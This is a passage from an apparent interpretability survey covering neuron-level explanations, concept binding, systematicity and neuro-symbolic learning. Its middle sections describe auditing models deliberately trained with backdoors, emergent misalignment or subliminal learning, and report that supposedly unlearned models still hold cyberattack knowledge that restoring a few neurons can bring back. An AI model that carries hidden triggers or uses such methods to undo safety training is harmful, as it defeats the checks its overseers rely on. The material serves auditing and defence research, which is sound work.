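Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he thinks that Cammarata's standard for a single meaning is too loose and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. Cammarata partly concedes the first point. He writes that the share of neurons with a single meaning depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing, and that the figure is only a rough guide.

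Weak activations matter because superposition could hide a concept in them. Suppose a concept adds 0.1 to each of 100 neurons. These additions form a vector of length 1, so a readout along its direction gives a clear value of 1 when the concept is present. An audit that ignores activations below 0.5 would miss the concept, even if it correctly described the strong activations of all 100 neurons. Cammarata replies that weak activations are mostly responses to related things. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. But this reply considers each neuron separately, so it doesn't address what weak activations across many neurons mean together.

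Nanda also worries that researchers may understand only part of what a neuron does. Knowing that a neuron detects pointed objects does not reveal what the network does when that neuron and others are active together.

The technical companion paper that the essay promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November, with Cammarata as a co-author. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so it does not directly check the percentages for Qwen3-32B, but it does answer some of the objections.

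When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero in each pass through the model, its prediction loss rose by 2.9%. Concepts hidden in weak activations therefore contribute little on average. But like Gerasimov and colleagues' unstable features, they may still matter on rare requests.

To judge less subjectively whether a neuron has one job, the researchers traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output, then grouped these small circuits into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one mode with far more effect than the others. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

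They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using only the description, a model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage, when the alternatives were random text. This test was easy because most random text is unrelated to the neuron's topic. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, passages about Utah would have been a harder test. A more demanding test replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, measured against the most that such a repair could achieve. The result is good evidence that the descriptions capture much of what the strong activations do, and it goes beyond the correlation scores of 2023 because it measures an effect on the model.

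Superposition could still occur even if individual neurons are readable. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, which all write into a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, so their output vectors must overlap. If each neuron represents a different concept and later layers can recover these concepts, the stream holds more features than it has dimensions, which is superposition by Shi and colleagues' definition. Goodfire's evidence counts against unrelated concepts sharing a neuron, but it doesn't establish how many features the residual stream holds.

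Results from older image networks also favour learned directions. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) compares the neurons of AlexNet with its principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. The neurons gave explanations that were less complete and harder to understand. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, ran three experiments with 481 people on two other image networks and concluded that dictionaries are a better basis for explanations than neurons. Cammarata could answer that old architectures produce messy neurons, as he found in the original InceptionV1. Repeating the experiments on his retrained version with independent judges would test this.

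### Neurons as detectors, steering vectors and audit tools

Two posts from the Anthropic Fellows Program in November 2026 consider the question in terms of practical use. The first, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), judges a neuron by what it adds to the model's output as well as by what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password cracker and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds the word "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the evangelist. The automatic description of what activates the neuron does not mention John.

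In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have one meaning, since a neuron could add one concept in one text and an unrelated one in another. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Facts were spread over many neurons, and the model usually got a fact wrong only after many of them were changed, but the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to that fact.

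*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests whether such neurons are useful for safety work. Either a Claude-based agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using the passages that activate them most, automatic descriptions, and a readout of what they add to the output. No step needed labelled examples or a newly trained dictionary.

The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search and similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. When used for steering, the neurons' output vectors wᵢ changed the model's behaviour about as well as vectors from trained methods. A neuron is therefore a sensible first choice where nobody has collected examples of the harm.

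Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron before and after finetuning, in models that researchers had deliberately trained to have a hidden behaviour. Some had a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when a certain trigger appears. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely, or subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's trait from seemingly unrelated data. Finetuning tended to reuse what neurons already did, so a neuron's old meaning gave the auditor a clue to the new behaviour. Neurons have an advantage over dictionaries here, because an autoencoder trained on the old model may not fit the new one. It is not yet clear how well the method works on hidden behaviours that nobody planted.

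### Unlearning that hides knowledge

The second post's most consequential result concerns unlearning, further training meant to make a model forget dangerous material while keeping its other abilities. Shone and Dunlap examined 23 public models that other researchers had trained to forget knowledge useful for cyberattacks. The standard test, WMDP-cyber, has 1,987 multiple-choice questions. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports that the models' accuracy on it had fallen towards chance while their general performance held up.

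Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the possible answers. Fourteen of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first for most of the questions the original model had answered correctly. The knowledge was therefore still in these models and easy to reach, since the test required no extra training.

The neurons helped explain how the scores had fallen. In the models that did best on the standard test, certain neurons became 20 to 100 times more active on text about cybersecurity but stayed weak on other text. Their activity added noise that disrupted the calculation of the answer. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, with the topic as the trigger. With other methods, including gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the forbidden text badly, the models instead seemed to compute the answer in the middle layers and suppress it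 near the end. The damage from these methods extended to unrelated text.

In some of the models, restoring a small group of altered neurons brought the lost answers back, while restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. This comparison provides causal evidence for the explanation. Someone with access to the weights might therefore be able to undo the unlearning by changing a few neurons.

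Damage to a model can also push the right answer out of first place, so the count of 14 does not show that the other nine models forgot anything. The researchers also did not test whether any of the models could help someone carry out an attack. They suspect that a trained model may be unable to forget such knowledge completely, because the knowledge is connected to so much else. They suggest keeping dangerous material separate as soon as training begins.

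### What would decide between the units

The decisive evidence for superposition would be a circuit of the kind Cammarata could not find, in which a concept is spread over neurons with unrelated meanings and later layers read it out as a unit. An experimenter could change that combination of activations while leaving every strong activation unchanged. If the model's behaviour changed as the concept's name predicts, a neuron-by-neuron description would have missed something the model uses. Repeated failures to find such circuits, especially on rare inputs, would strengthen the case for single neurons as the right units.

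To find out whether neurons or dictionaries of learned directions are better for tracing how a model reaches an answer, researchers should compare them on many varied tasks, with circuits of equal size and descriptions of equal length, and count the dictionary's reconstruction error against it. Arora and colleagues found the two roughly tied on one grammatical task. Dictionaries would be worth the extra work if their circuits predicted the effects of new interventions better. For removing knowledge, researchers should compare the two by checking whether the knowledge stays gone after someone restores a few units or asks for it in another way.

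For a safety monitor, it matters more that a unit matches a concept named in the policy than that it is natural for the network. Even a perfectly interpretable neuron may not match one. For example, a neuron may respond only to V shapes, but a rule about cars could use it only in combination with others, such as neurons for wheels and windows.

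## How concepts combine inside a network

Many tasks require a network to combine concepts, such as recognising a red car or naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The simplest place to look for these combinations is in single neurons, because a neuron that seems to mix several concepts may be responding to a logical combination of them.

### Neurons as logical formulas

Bau and colleagues labeled each unit of an image network with the single concept that best overlapped its strongest activations. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) also allowed labels that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Suppose a neuron is active on 1,000 pixels, and "water" covers 3,000 pixels, including 800 where the neuron is active. The intersection over union is 800/3,200 = 0.25. If 2,000 of the water pixels are blue and the neuron is active on only 100 of them, "water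 AND NOT blue" covers 1,000 pixels, and the neuron is active on 700 of these. The score rises to 700/1,300 = 0.54.

The possible formulas are too numerous to test them all. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, estimate that doing so would take 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations for the settings Mu and Andreas used. The original method therefore uses beam search. It takes the ten best formulas so far, extends each with one more concept in every possible way, keeps the ten best results, and repeats this up to a maximum length.

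Mu and Andreas applied the search to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene-recognition network. The average score rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Part of this gain is automatic, because a longer formula has more freedom to fit the same images, and 0.099 is still a small overlap. But some of the longer descriptions were clearly better. The best single-concept label for one unit was "bullring", which scored 0.05. A ten-concept formula for the same unit scored 0.17. It covered bullrings, baseball fields, tennis courts and other sports grounds, but excluded football fields.

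The researchers then inspected 128 neurons by hand. They judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination and 31% to at least some unrelated things. In 28 of the 88 meaningful cases, the concepts had only their appearance in common. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" described a neuron that responded to vertical rails, which the dataset had no label for. A list of unrelated words can therefore stand for a single visual feature, as it did for the neuron that Cammarata described as a detector of V shapes.

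Later work addressed several weaknesses of the method. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) object that the formulas describe only a neuron's highest activations, so they compute separate formulas for several ranges of activation. La Rosa and Gilpin's 2025 algorithm is guaranteed to find the best formula of a given length. Using it, they found that beam search had missed the best formula in 10–40% of cases when concepts overlapped. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) replaces human labels with labels from another model, so a user can add a missing concept.

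Mu and Andreas also used the formulas to find errors made by a network that decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. One neuron responded to the word "nobody" in the second sentence and pushed the answer towards "contradiction". The network correctly judged that "The ladies are cooking" follows from a sentence about three women preparing a meal. When the researchers changed the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", which the first neither implies nor contradicts, the network answered "contradiction".

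In the scene network, accuracy tended to be higher on images that activated neurons with well-fitting formulas (a correlation of 0.31). In the sentence network, accuracy tended to be lower when such neurons were active (−0.60). A few words rarely determine how two sentences relate, so a neuron that a short formula describes well is probably using a shortcut and can be a sign of a fault.

The researchers also edited photographs. Colouring the water blue changed "swimming hole" to "grotto" in several networks, which suggests a bias in their shared training data. Pasting an igloo into a corridor changed the network's answer to "clean room", because a neuron that contributed to "clean room" also responded to ice. The igloo edit worked only in the network they had analysed.

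Mu and Andreas warn against treating the formulas as causal proof. The edited inputs are stronger evidence than the overlap scores. But even an accurate formula only describes when a neuron is active, not how the network computes that activation. For example, a neuron that fits "water AND NOT blue" may never receive a signal that represents "blue".

### Adding concept vectors

If concepts are directions in activation space, a network could represent a combination by adding them. Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, call concept vectors compositional if

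R(red car) = w₁ R(red) + w₂ R(car)

for some positive weights w₁ and w₂, where R(c) is the vector for concept c. An investigator could then build a detector for red cars from two known directions without collecting pictures of red cars.

To test whether real models work this way, Stein and colleagues computed a vector for each concept by averaging the activations of labelled examples. In CLIP, colour vectors were roughly at right angles to shape vectors, but vectors for different colours were not at right angles to each other. The right angles between colours and shapes matter when concept vectors are added, as a two-dimensional example shows. If the horizontal axis runs from blue to red and the vertical axis from bird to car, a red car is at (0.7, 0.7), a blue car at (−0.7, 0.7) and a red bird at (0.7, −0.7). Adding (1, 0) for "red" to (0, 1) for "car" gives (1, 1), which has a cosine similarity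 of 1 with the red car and 0 with the other two.

Suppose an extraction method returns (0.8, 0.6) for "red", perhaps because many red things in its images were cars. This direction still separates red from blue perfectly, since everything red scores positive and everything blue scores negative. But adding it to "car" gives "car" too much weight. The blue car now scores 0.32 and the red bird −0.32, although each has one of the two properties. A direction can therefore detect its own concept perfectly and still combine badly with others.

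Stein and colleagues found this problem in standard extraction methods. They trained a linear model to recognise each combination from the scores of its two parts. The table shows the mean average precision, which is 1 if the model ranks all examples of each combination above the other examples. The image representations came from CLIP and the statement representations from a Llama 2 model.

| Source of the concept vectors | Coloured shapes | Birds (colour and size) | Statements (topic and truth) |
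|---|---|---|---|
| Averages of labelled examples | 1.000 | 0.808 | 0.625 |
| Principal components | 0.981 | 0.663 | 0.467 |
| Clustering (ACE) | 0.834 | 0.651 | 0.551 |
| Dictionary learning | 0.891 | 0.650 | 0.533 |
| Stein and colleagues' method | 1.000 | 0.648 | 0.545 |
| Random directions | 0.568 | 0.445 | 0.461 |

Principal components are all at right angles to each other, which is wrong for red and green. Clustering and dictionary learning allow any angle, so nothing keeps colour apart from shape. The researchers' own method, Compositional Concept Extraction, finds one group of related concepts at a time:

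1. It searches for a small subspace in which the activations form clear clusters.
2. It takes the centres of these clusters as concepts that exclude each other, such as the colours.
3. It removes the subspace from all activations and repeats the search, so that the next group, perhaps the shapes, is at right angles to the first.

The user must choose the number of groups, the number of concepts in each and the size of the subspaces in advance. On coloured shapes, the method recovered the averaged vectors almost exactly, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.99, compared with 0.75 for the best alternative. Its vectors were also closest to the averages on the other two datasets, but as the table shows, they did not combine better there than the best older method's vectors. The averages reached only 0.625 on the statements, so addition may poorly describe how the model combines topic and truth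 there.

In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) prove that, under standard training and certain conditions, a model can handle unseen combinations of concepts only if its activations are sums of one part per concept, with the parts for different concepts at right angles. CLIP and two other vision models had this structure only partially, and the models that had more of it did better on unseen combinations.

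Some phrases don't mean the sum of their parts. Stein and colleagues give the example of "hot dog", which is neither hot in the relevant sense nor a dog. A sum also ignores grouping, so "small" applied to a blue car and "small blue" applied to a car give the same vector.

### Why sums cannot bind

Addition fails more seriously when a scene contains two objects, because the order of the terms makes no difference:

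(red + square) + (blue + circle) = (blue + square) + (red + circle)

If an activation were exactly this sum, no probe, however complex, could identify which scene produced it. A sum therefore cannot solve the binding problem. A moderation rule can run into the same problem, because "A threatens B" and "B threatens A" contain the same concepts.

Paul Smolensky proposed a solution in 1990, the tensor product, written ⊗. It multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other and arranges the results in a grid. Let red be (1, 0) and blue (0, 1), and let square be (1, 0) and circle (0, 1). The scene with a red square and a blue circle is red ⊗ square + blue ⊗ circle, which gives this grid:

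| | Square | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 |
| Blue | 0 | 1 |

The scene with a blue square and a red circle has the ones and zeros swapped, so the two scenes now have different grids. To find the colour of the square in the scene with the red square, the network multiplies that scene's grid by the vector for "square", which gives the first column, (1, 0), or red. The answer is exact if the shape vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. If they overlap, the answer also includes some blue.

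*Creating Intelligence* (2026) points out that binding also preserves similarity. If "circle" and "oval" have a cosine similarity of 0.9, so do "red circle" and "red oval", because the similarity of two tensor products is the product of the similarities of their parts. What a network learns about red circles can therefore carry over to red ovals. The drawback is that binding two vectors with 1,000 entries each gives a grid with a million entries, and binding a third property gives a billion. Later schemes compress the grid back to the original length, but then the network can recover the parts only approximately.

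### Binding in CLIP

When CLIP matches pictures with captions, it behaves as if it had only the sum of their concepts. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) gave CLIP images of two objects, each with a correct caption and one with the attributes swapped. CLIP chose the correct caption 50–56% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

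They then trained linear probes on the image embedding alone (the single vector that CLIP produces for an image) to predict the colour of a particular object, such as the cube. On simple coloured shapes, these probes were 96% accurate, compared with 12% for guessing among eight colours. Probes on the caption embedding were 100% accurate. Another probe detected a single red sphere among red cubes and green spheres with over 80% accuracy, even with 35 objects in the image. A list of the concepts present could not reveal the red sphere, because the list is the same with or without it.

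The researchers also trained a version of CLIP to recognise attributes without linking them to objects, and probes on this version were still 66% accurate for images and 85% for captions. High probe accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of binding than it seems, especially for captions, where probes on the original CLIP were only 15 points more accurate.

Probes could decode the binding from both the image and caption embeddings, but the score that compares the embeddings did not use it. The two encoders apparently store the binding in different forms. The probes' directions for images and captions had a cosine similarity of only 0.2 on the coloured shapes. When Koishigarina and colleagues trained a single matrix to transform the caption embeddings, using swapped captions as negative examples, accuracy at choosing the right caption rose from 58% to 95% on new images. They suggest that CLIP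 never aligned the two forms because a list of concepts is usually enough to match a photograph to its caption.

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, found that CLIP's embedding of a scene with two objects was close to the sum of two object vectors, for example one for "red square" and one for "blue circle". On one dataset, these sums accounted for 90–92% of the variance in the caption embeddings and 75–84% in the image embeddings. When the researchers subtracted one object's vector and added another's, probes usually recognised the new object.

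Each object vector is in turn roughly the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. If it were exactly that sum, the two scenes would again have identical vectors, so the information about which colour belongs to which shape must be in the remainder. In CLIP, this remainder follows no simple rule that works for all combinations. The model has to memorise much of it for each object, so there is little to make the image and caption encoders produce matching vectors for objects they have not seen. This limit is not inherent in such models. Small transformers trained from scratch on enough combinations learned to multiply colour and shape information, much as a tensor product does, and could recognise new combinations.

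*TIE* and a study by Huang and colleagues examine where models store or create bindings. *TIE* (2026) studies CLIP's text encoder as used in image generators. Blocking attention to an attribute word in the encoder's first layer raised the rate at which the target concept was missing from generated images by 58.5 percentage points. Blocking function words changed the encoder's output 8.4 times as much but raised that rate by only 1.5 points. The first layer therefore seems to matter for attaching attributes to objects.

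Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measure binding in bits. Let F list the features present in a scene, O the objects, and Z the activations. The binding information that goes beyond the features is

I(O; Z | F) = H(O | F) − H(O | Z, F)

where H is the remaining uncertainty. If someone knows that a scene contains red, blue, a square and a circle, and the two arrangements are equally likely, the uncertainty H(O | F) is 1 bit. Activations that only add up the features leave it at 1 bit, so they contain no binding information. If the activations reduced it to 0.6 bits, they would contain 0.4.

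The researchers applied the measure to vision transformers, which keep one vector for each patch of the image and one that summarises the whole image. They found less than half of the binding information in the summary vector, mostly in a form that requires multiplying pairs of entries to read, and almost all of it in the patch vectors together. The figure for the summary vector is a lower limit, because a weak probe can miss information. Still, much of the binding seems to be lost, or to become hard to read, when the model compresses an image into one vector.

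### Binding labels in language models

A language model doesn't have to compress everything into one vector, because it keeps a separate one for each token. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models use this to attach matching labels. Consider a text in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. The activations are approximately

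h(Alice) = f(Alice) + b₁ and h(France) = g(France) + c₁

h(Bob) = f(Bob) + b₂ and h(Thailand) = g(Thailand) + c₂

The vectors f and g encode the content. The vectors b₁ and c₁ are a matching pair of labels, which the researchers call binding IDs. The model identifies where Alice lives by finding the place whose label matches hers.

They tested this account by estimating the difference between the two labels, b₂ − b₁. When they added this difference to Alice's activation and subtracted it from Bob's, the model placed Alice in Thailand and Bob in France. Swapping the countries' labels had the same effect, and swapping both pairs restored the original answers. They found the mechanism in the larger Pythia and LLaMA models.

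The labels are also sums, but they avoid the problem with the squares and circles because Alice and Bob have separate vectors. A safety monitor that averages the activations of a whole text would lose this separation. It could detect that the text contains a threat and two people, but might not detect who threatens whom. It is also unclear how CLIP, which has a single vector per input, could use a similar mechanism, as Uselis and colleagues note in their study of binding.

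### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Binding keeps known facts apart, but a conclusion often requires a concept that is not in the text. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model has to either work out "Texas" or remember a direct link between Dallas and Austin. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated which method Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku uses.

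They replaced the model's MLPs with a network of sparse features that imitates what the MLPs compute, so they could estimate how strongly each feature affects features in later layers. They then grouped related features by hand. The main path ran as follows:

1. "Dallas" activated features for Texas.
2. "Capital" activated features that make the model more likely to name a capital.
3. Both groups activated features for saying "Austin".

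A weaker path led straight from "Dallas" to "Austin". The model therefore combined a genuine two-step inference with a memorised association.

The researchers had found the links in an imitation of the model, so they tested them by intervening in the real one. They recorded the California features on a similar prompt about Oakland, then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones. The model output "Sacramento". With Georgia features, it output "Atlanta". The prompt still contained "Dallas" each time, so the answer depended on the intermediate concept, and the later steps could use a different state in its place.

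This is strong evidence for one inference, and a similar experiment with neurons by Arora and colleagues supports it. It is unclear how typical that inference is. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The imitation is also imperfect, and it does not explain why attention moves information from one token to another.

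Texas is an example of a concept that a model works out and then keeps available for a later step. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) gives a general account of such concepts. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of human cognition in which many specialised processes share a small store, and whatever enters the store becomes available to all of them. In the paper's account, the representations that a language model can put into words serve as this store. "Texas" would then be available to any later step that needed the state, whether to name its capital, its governor or its neighbours. The concepts an observer can read would therefore also be ones the model uses in its own later steps.

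### The dispute over systematicity

The Texas experiment bears on an old argument about whether neural networks can reason. In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks are the wrong kind of system to explain human thought. Their argument starts from systematicity, the observation that people who have one mental ability also have closely related ones. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", and anyone who sees that "A and B" implies "A" can apply this to any two statements.

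A symbol system explains this easily because its representations have parts and its operations depend on how those parts are arranged, so one rule covers every A and B. In a neural network, units only activate other units, so a network could learn one sentence without the other. If it happened to learn both, its architecture would not explain why. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that someone could build a symbol system out of neurons, but the symbols would then provide the explanation. Smolensky's tensor products show that vectors can have parts and structure, but not that training produces such vectors, which became the main point of dispute.

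In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni claimed that suitable training was enough to make a neural network generalise systematically. They trained a small transformer on 100,000 short episodes, each with its own invented language. In one episode, "fep" meant doing something twice and "gazzer" meant doing it three times. The network saw a few examples that translated phrases into rows of coloured dots, and then had to translate new phrases. According to Lake and Baroni, it generalised as systematically as people did.

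Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, dispute this. They point out that the names of words and colours are arbitrary, and that if these names are ignored, 179 of the 200 test episodes used a combination of rules that had already occurred in training. They also ran the trained network ten times on each test phrase. In the three worst episodes, it was right only 41%, 52% and 54% of the time. In one of them, it kept treating "fep" as "three times", although the examples made clear that the two words differed. Elsewhere, it grouped the words of similar phrases inconsistently.

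The first criticism is more serious, because a network that scores well on familiar combinations may still fail on new ones. The second shows that the network makes unsystematic errors, but the three worst of 200 episodes do not show how common such errors are. Woydt and colleagues conclude that neural networks in general have not yet achieved systematic composition. This goes well beyond their evidence, which comes from one small network that had to answer in a single step. They themselves argue that systematic learners need to check and correct their own rules, and they count recent language models trained to reason as important progress in this direction.

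Results from larger models also count against the general conclusion. In Lake and Baroni's earlier SCAN test, networks had to translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and those trained on short commands usually failed on longer ones. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave a version of GPT-3 only 14 examples and had it split each command into simpler parts. The model solved at least 99% of the test, compared with 16% when it reasoned step by step without splitting the commands. It may have seen SCAN in training, but that would not explain the difference between the two prompting methods.

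These scores measure behaviour, which Fodor and Pylyshyn could attribute to a lucky approximation, but experiments on models' internals address their argument more directly. Binding IDs separate the content of a representation from its place in a structure, and the Texas experiment showed an operation, "name the capital", that works on whichever state the model supplies. Both are close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn said networks would lack, and models learned both through ordinary training.

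Composition in these models only partly matches a symbolic rule. A symbolic rule applies equally to everything of the right type, but Lindsey and colleagues sometimes had to activate the substitute features more strongly when those features represented something other than a US state, such as China. The direct path from Dallas to Austin also has no counterpart in a symbolic rule. Composition therefore seems to be real, but more reliable for some concepts than for others. This is a reason to supply the logic from outside the network when a safety rule has to hold in every case.

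## Training networks and logical rules together

Neuro-symbolic systems use a neural network to recognise concepts and a logic program to draw conclusions from them, because the logic program cannot find the concepts in a photograph itself. In the freight-train system that Lee and colleagues describe, the network was trained before the rules were added. Other systems train the network through the rules, so it can learn concepts that nobody has labelled.

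### How an error passes through a rule

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, introduced a programming language for such systems and tested it on adding two handwritten digits. A training example consists of two images and their total, such as a 3, a 5 and the number 8. Nobody tells the network which digit each image shows. The program needs only one rule:

addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, A), digit(Y, B), Z is A + B

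This means that images X and Y have the total Z if X shows digit A, Y shows digit B, and Z = A + B. For each image, the network supplies the "digit" part as ten probabilities, one per digit, that add up to 1.

To find the probability of a total, the program lists every pair of digits with that total, multiplies the two probabilities in each pair and adds the products. A total of 1 has two pairs, (0, 1) and (1, 0). If p stands for the first image's probabilities and q for the second's, then

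P(total = 1) = p₀q₁ + p₁q₀

With p₀ = 0.8, p₁ = 0.1, q₀ = 0.3 and q₁ = 0.6, this is 0.48 + 0.03 = 0.51. If the correct total is 1, the loss is −ln 0.51, or about 0.67.

To reduce the loss, DeepProbLog computes how P changes with each of the network's outputs. The derivative is q₁ = 0.6 for p₀ and q₀ = 0.3 for p₁. It is zero for the first image's other digits, since none of them can be part of a total of 1. DeepProbLog passes these derivatives to the network, which then trains as usual. As Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues explain in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), this works because probabilities change smoothly, whereas a statement that is only true or false provides no gradient to follow.

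The ten probabilities for an image must sum to 1, so training raises a digit's score only if its derivative is above the current value of P, here 0.51. For the first image, training therefore raises the score for 0 and lowers the score for 1, although a 1 would also fit the total. For the second image, it does the opposite. The total acted as a label for both digits, but the network's initial probabilities determined which of the two possible pairs training reinforced.

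DeepProbLog learned faster and was more accurate than an ordinary network that sorted pairs of images directly into the 19 possible totals. After training on single digits, it could also add three-digit numbers with only a small change to the program, though somewhat less accurately because errors accumulate. *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) reports that its accuracy on single-digit sums is 97.2%. Adding three-digit numbers involves six images instead of two, so accuracy would fall to roughly 0.972³, or 92%.

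In another test, the program contained a sorting procedure, and the network only had to learn when to swap two neighbouring numbers. After training on lists of four numbers, DeepProbLog sorted lists of 64 with 100% accuracy, compared with 21% for an earlier system, differentiable Forth. Because the program supplied the procedure, which has to work for lists of any length, this result provides little evidence about whether a network could have learned it by itself.

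Summing over all combinations can become expensive. Two digits have 100 combinations, but six have a million. DeepProbLog reduces the cost by compiling the rules into a diagram that reuses partial results, although this does not help enough in the worst case. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, compare it with three other designs:

- Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth, so they don't need the full sum, but the softened rule may differ from the original.
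- Abductive learning works backwards. It looks for the concept values closest to the network's prediction that would give the correct answer, and trains the network on those.
- The semantic loss penalises the network during training when its concepts and answers break the rule. Afterwards the network runs alone, which is fast, but nothing prevents it from breaking the rule on a new input.

The last difference matters for a safety rule because DeepProbLog gives zero probability to any answer that contradicts the rule, given the predicted concepts, whereas the semantic loss only makes such answers less likely.

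### Rules that a network writes

All of these designs need someone to write the rules first, but the Deep Concept Reasoner of Barbiero and colleagues learns them. Like concept embedding models, it gives each concept a vector as well as a truth degree between 0 and 1. For each class, two small networks use each concept's vector to build a rule. One determines whether the concept is relevant, and the other determines whether the rule requires it to be present or absent. The resulting rule uses only the truth degrees.

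For a photograph of a banana, the rule might be "yellow and not round":

| Concept | Truth degree | Part in the rule | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 0.9 | Irrelevant | 1 |
| Round | 0.1 | Should be absent | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
| Yellow | 0.7 | Should be present | 0.7 |

"And" takes the smallest value, so the score for "banana" is 0.7. An irrelevant concept gets the value 1, which can never lower the result. Relevance can also be a matter of degree. If rᵢ is the relevance of concept i and ℓᵢ its value when fully relevant, the score is

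ŷ = minᵢ max(1 − rᵢ, ℓᵢ)

The Deep Concept Reasoner was 97.4% accurate on the digit-addition task without being given the rules of addition, while four systems that had the rules scored between 97.2% and 98.0%. The rules it learned were correct. For a total of 17, for example, it required a 9 and an 8 in either order. In a test on XOR, where the answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, one of its apparent mistakes was an error in the data.

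The system generates a new rule for each input, which makes the rules less transparent than they look. Joining all the rules for a class with "or" gives an overview, but Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that this may not match the model's exact reasoning. The system improved on other interpretable models by up to about 25% in ROC AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. The gains were largest on tasks where the truth degrees lacked information that the vectors contained, and that information can only have entered through the choice of rule. A reader can check that "yellow and not round" gives 0.7 but can't see why the system chose that rule for this photograph, so something like leakage is still possible.

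*CLMN* (2025) applies a similar design to language models. According to the paper, a classifier using only the learned rules would perform badly because it would ignore much of the information in the model's feature vectors.

Other systems let a person correct what the model has learned. In *Right for the Right Concept*, Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021) trained a model on scenes of simple objects in which a colour happened to accompany a class. A user could tell the model not to rely on colour, an instruction that is hard to express by marking pixels on a heat map. Pix2Code (Wüst et al., 2024) represents a visual concept as a short program over the objects in a picture, so a person can read it and edit a faulty line. Leakage can undermine such corrections, as it does in bottleneck models.

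### Right answers from wrong concepts

In the addition task, only the totals connect the network's outputs to actual digits. With some rules, the connection is too weak to prevent reasoning shortcuts, in which a system gives correct answers that obey its rules but has learned the wrong concepts.

XOR is the simplest example. Suppose the network has to recognise two bits, c₁ and c₂, but the training data contain only the value of c₁ XOR c₂. If it reports every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, all its answers are still correct:

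| Actual bits | Reported bits | XOR of either pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

More data cannot help, because the flipped network makes no mistakes from which it could learn.

The flip is the only shortcut if the same network classifies each bit separately. A network that sees both bits at once has more freedom. It can report 00 and 11 each as either 00 or 11, which gives four possibilities, and there are four more for 01 and 10. Of the 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, one is correct and 15 are shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues give a general way to count them. If the training data include every combination of concepts and the network can learn any mapping between them, then

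number of shortcuts = (M₁^M₁ × M₂^M₂ × …) − 1

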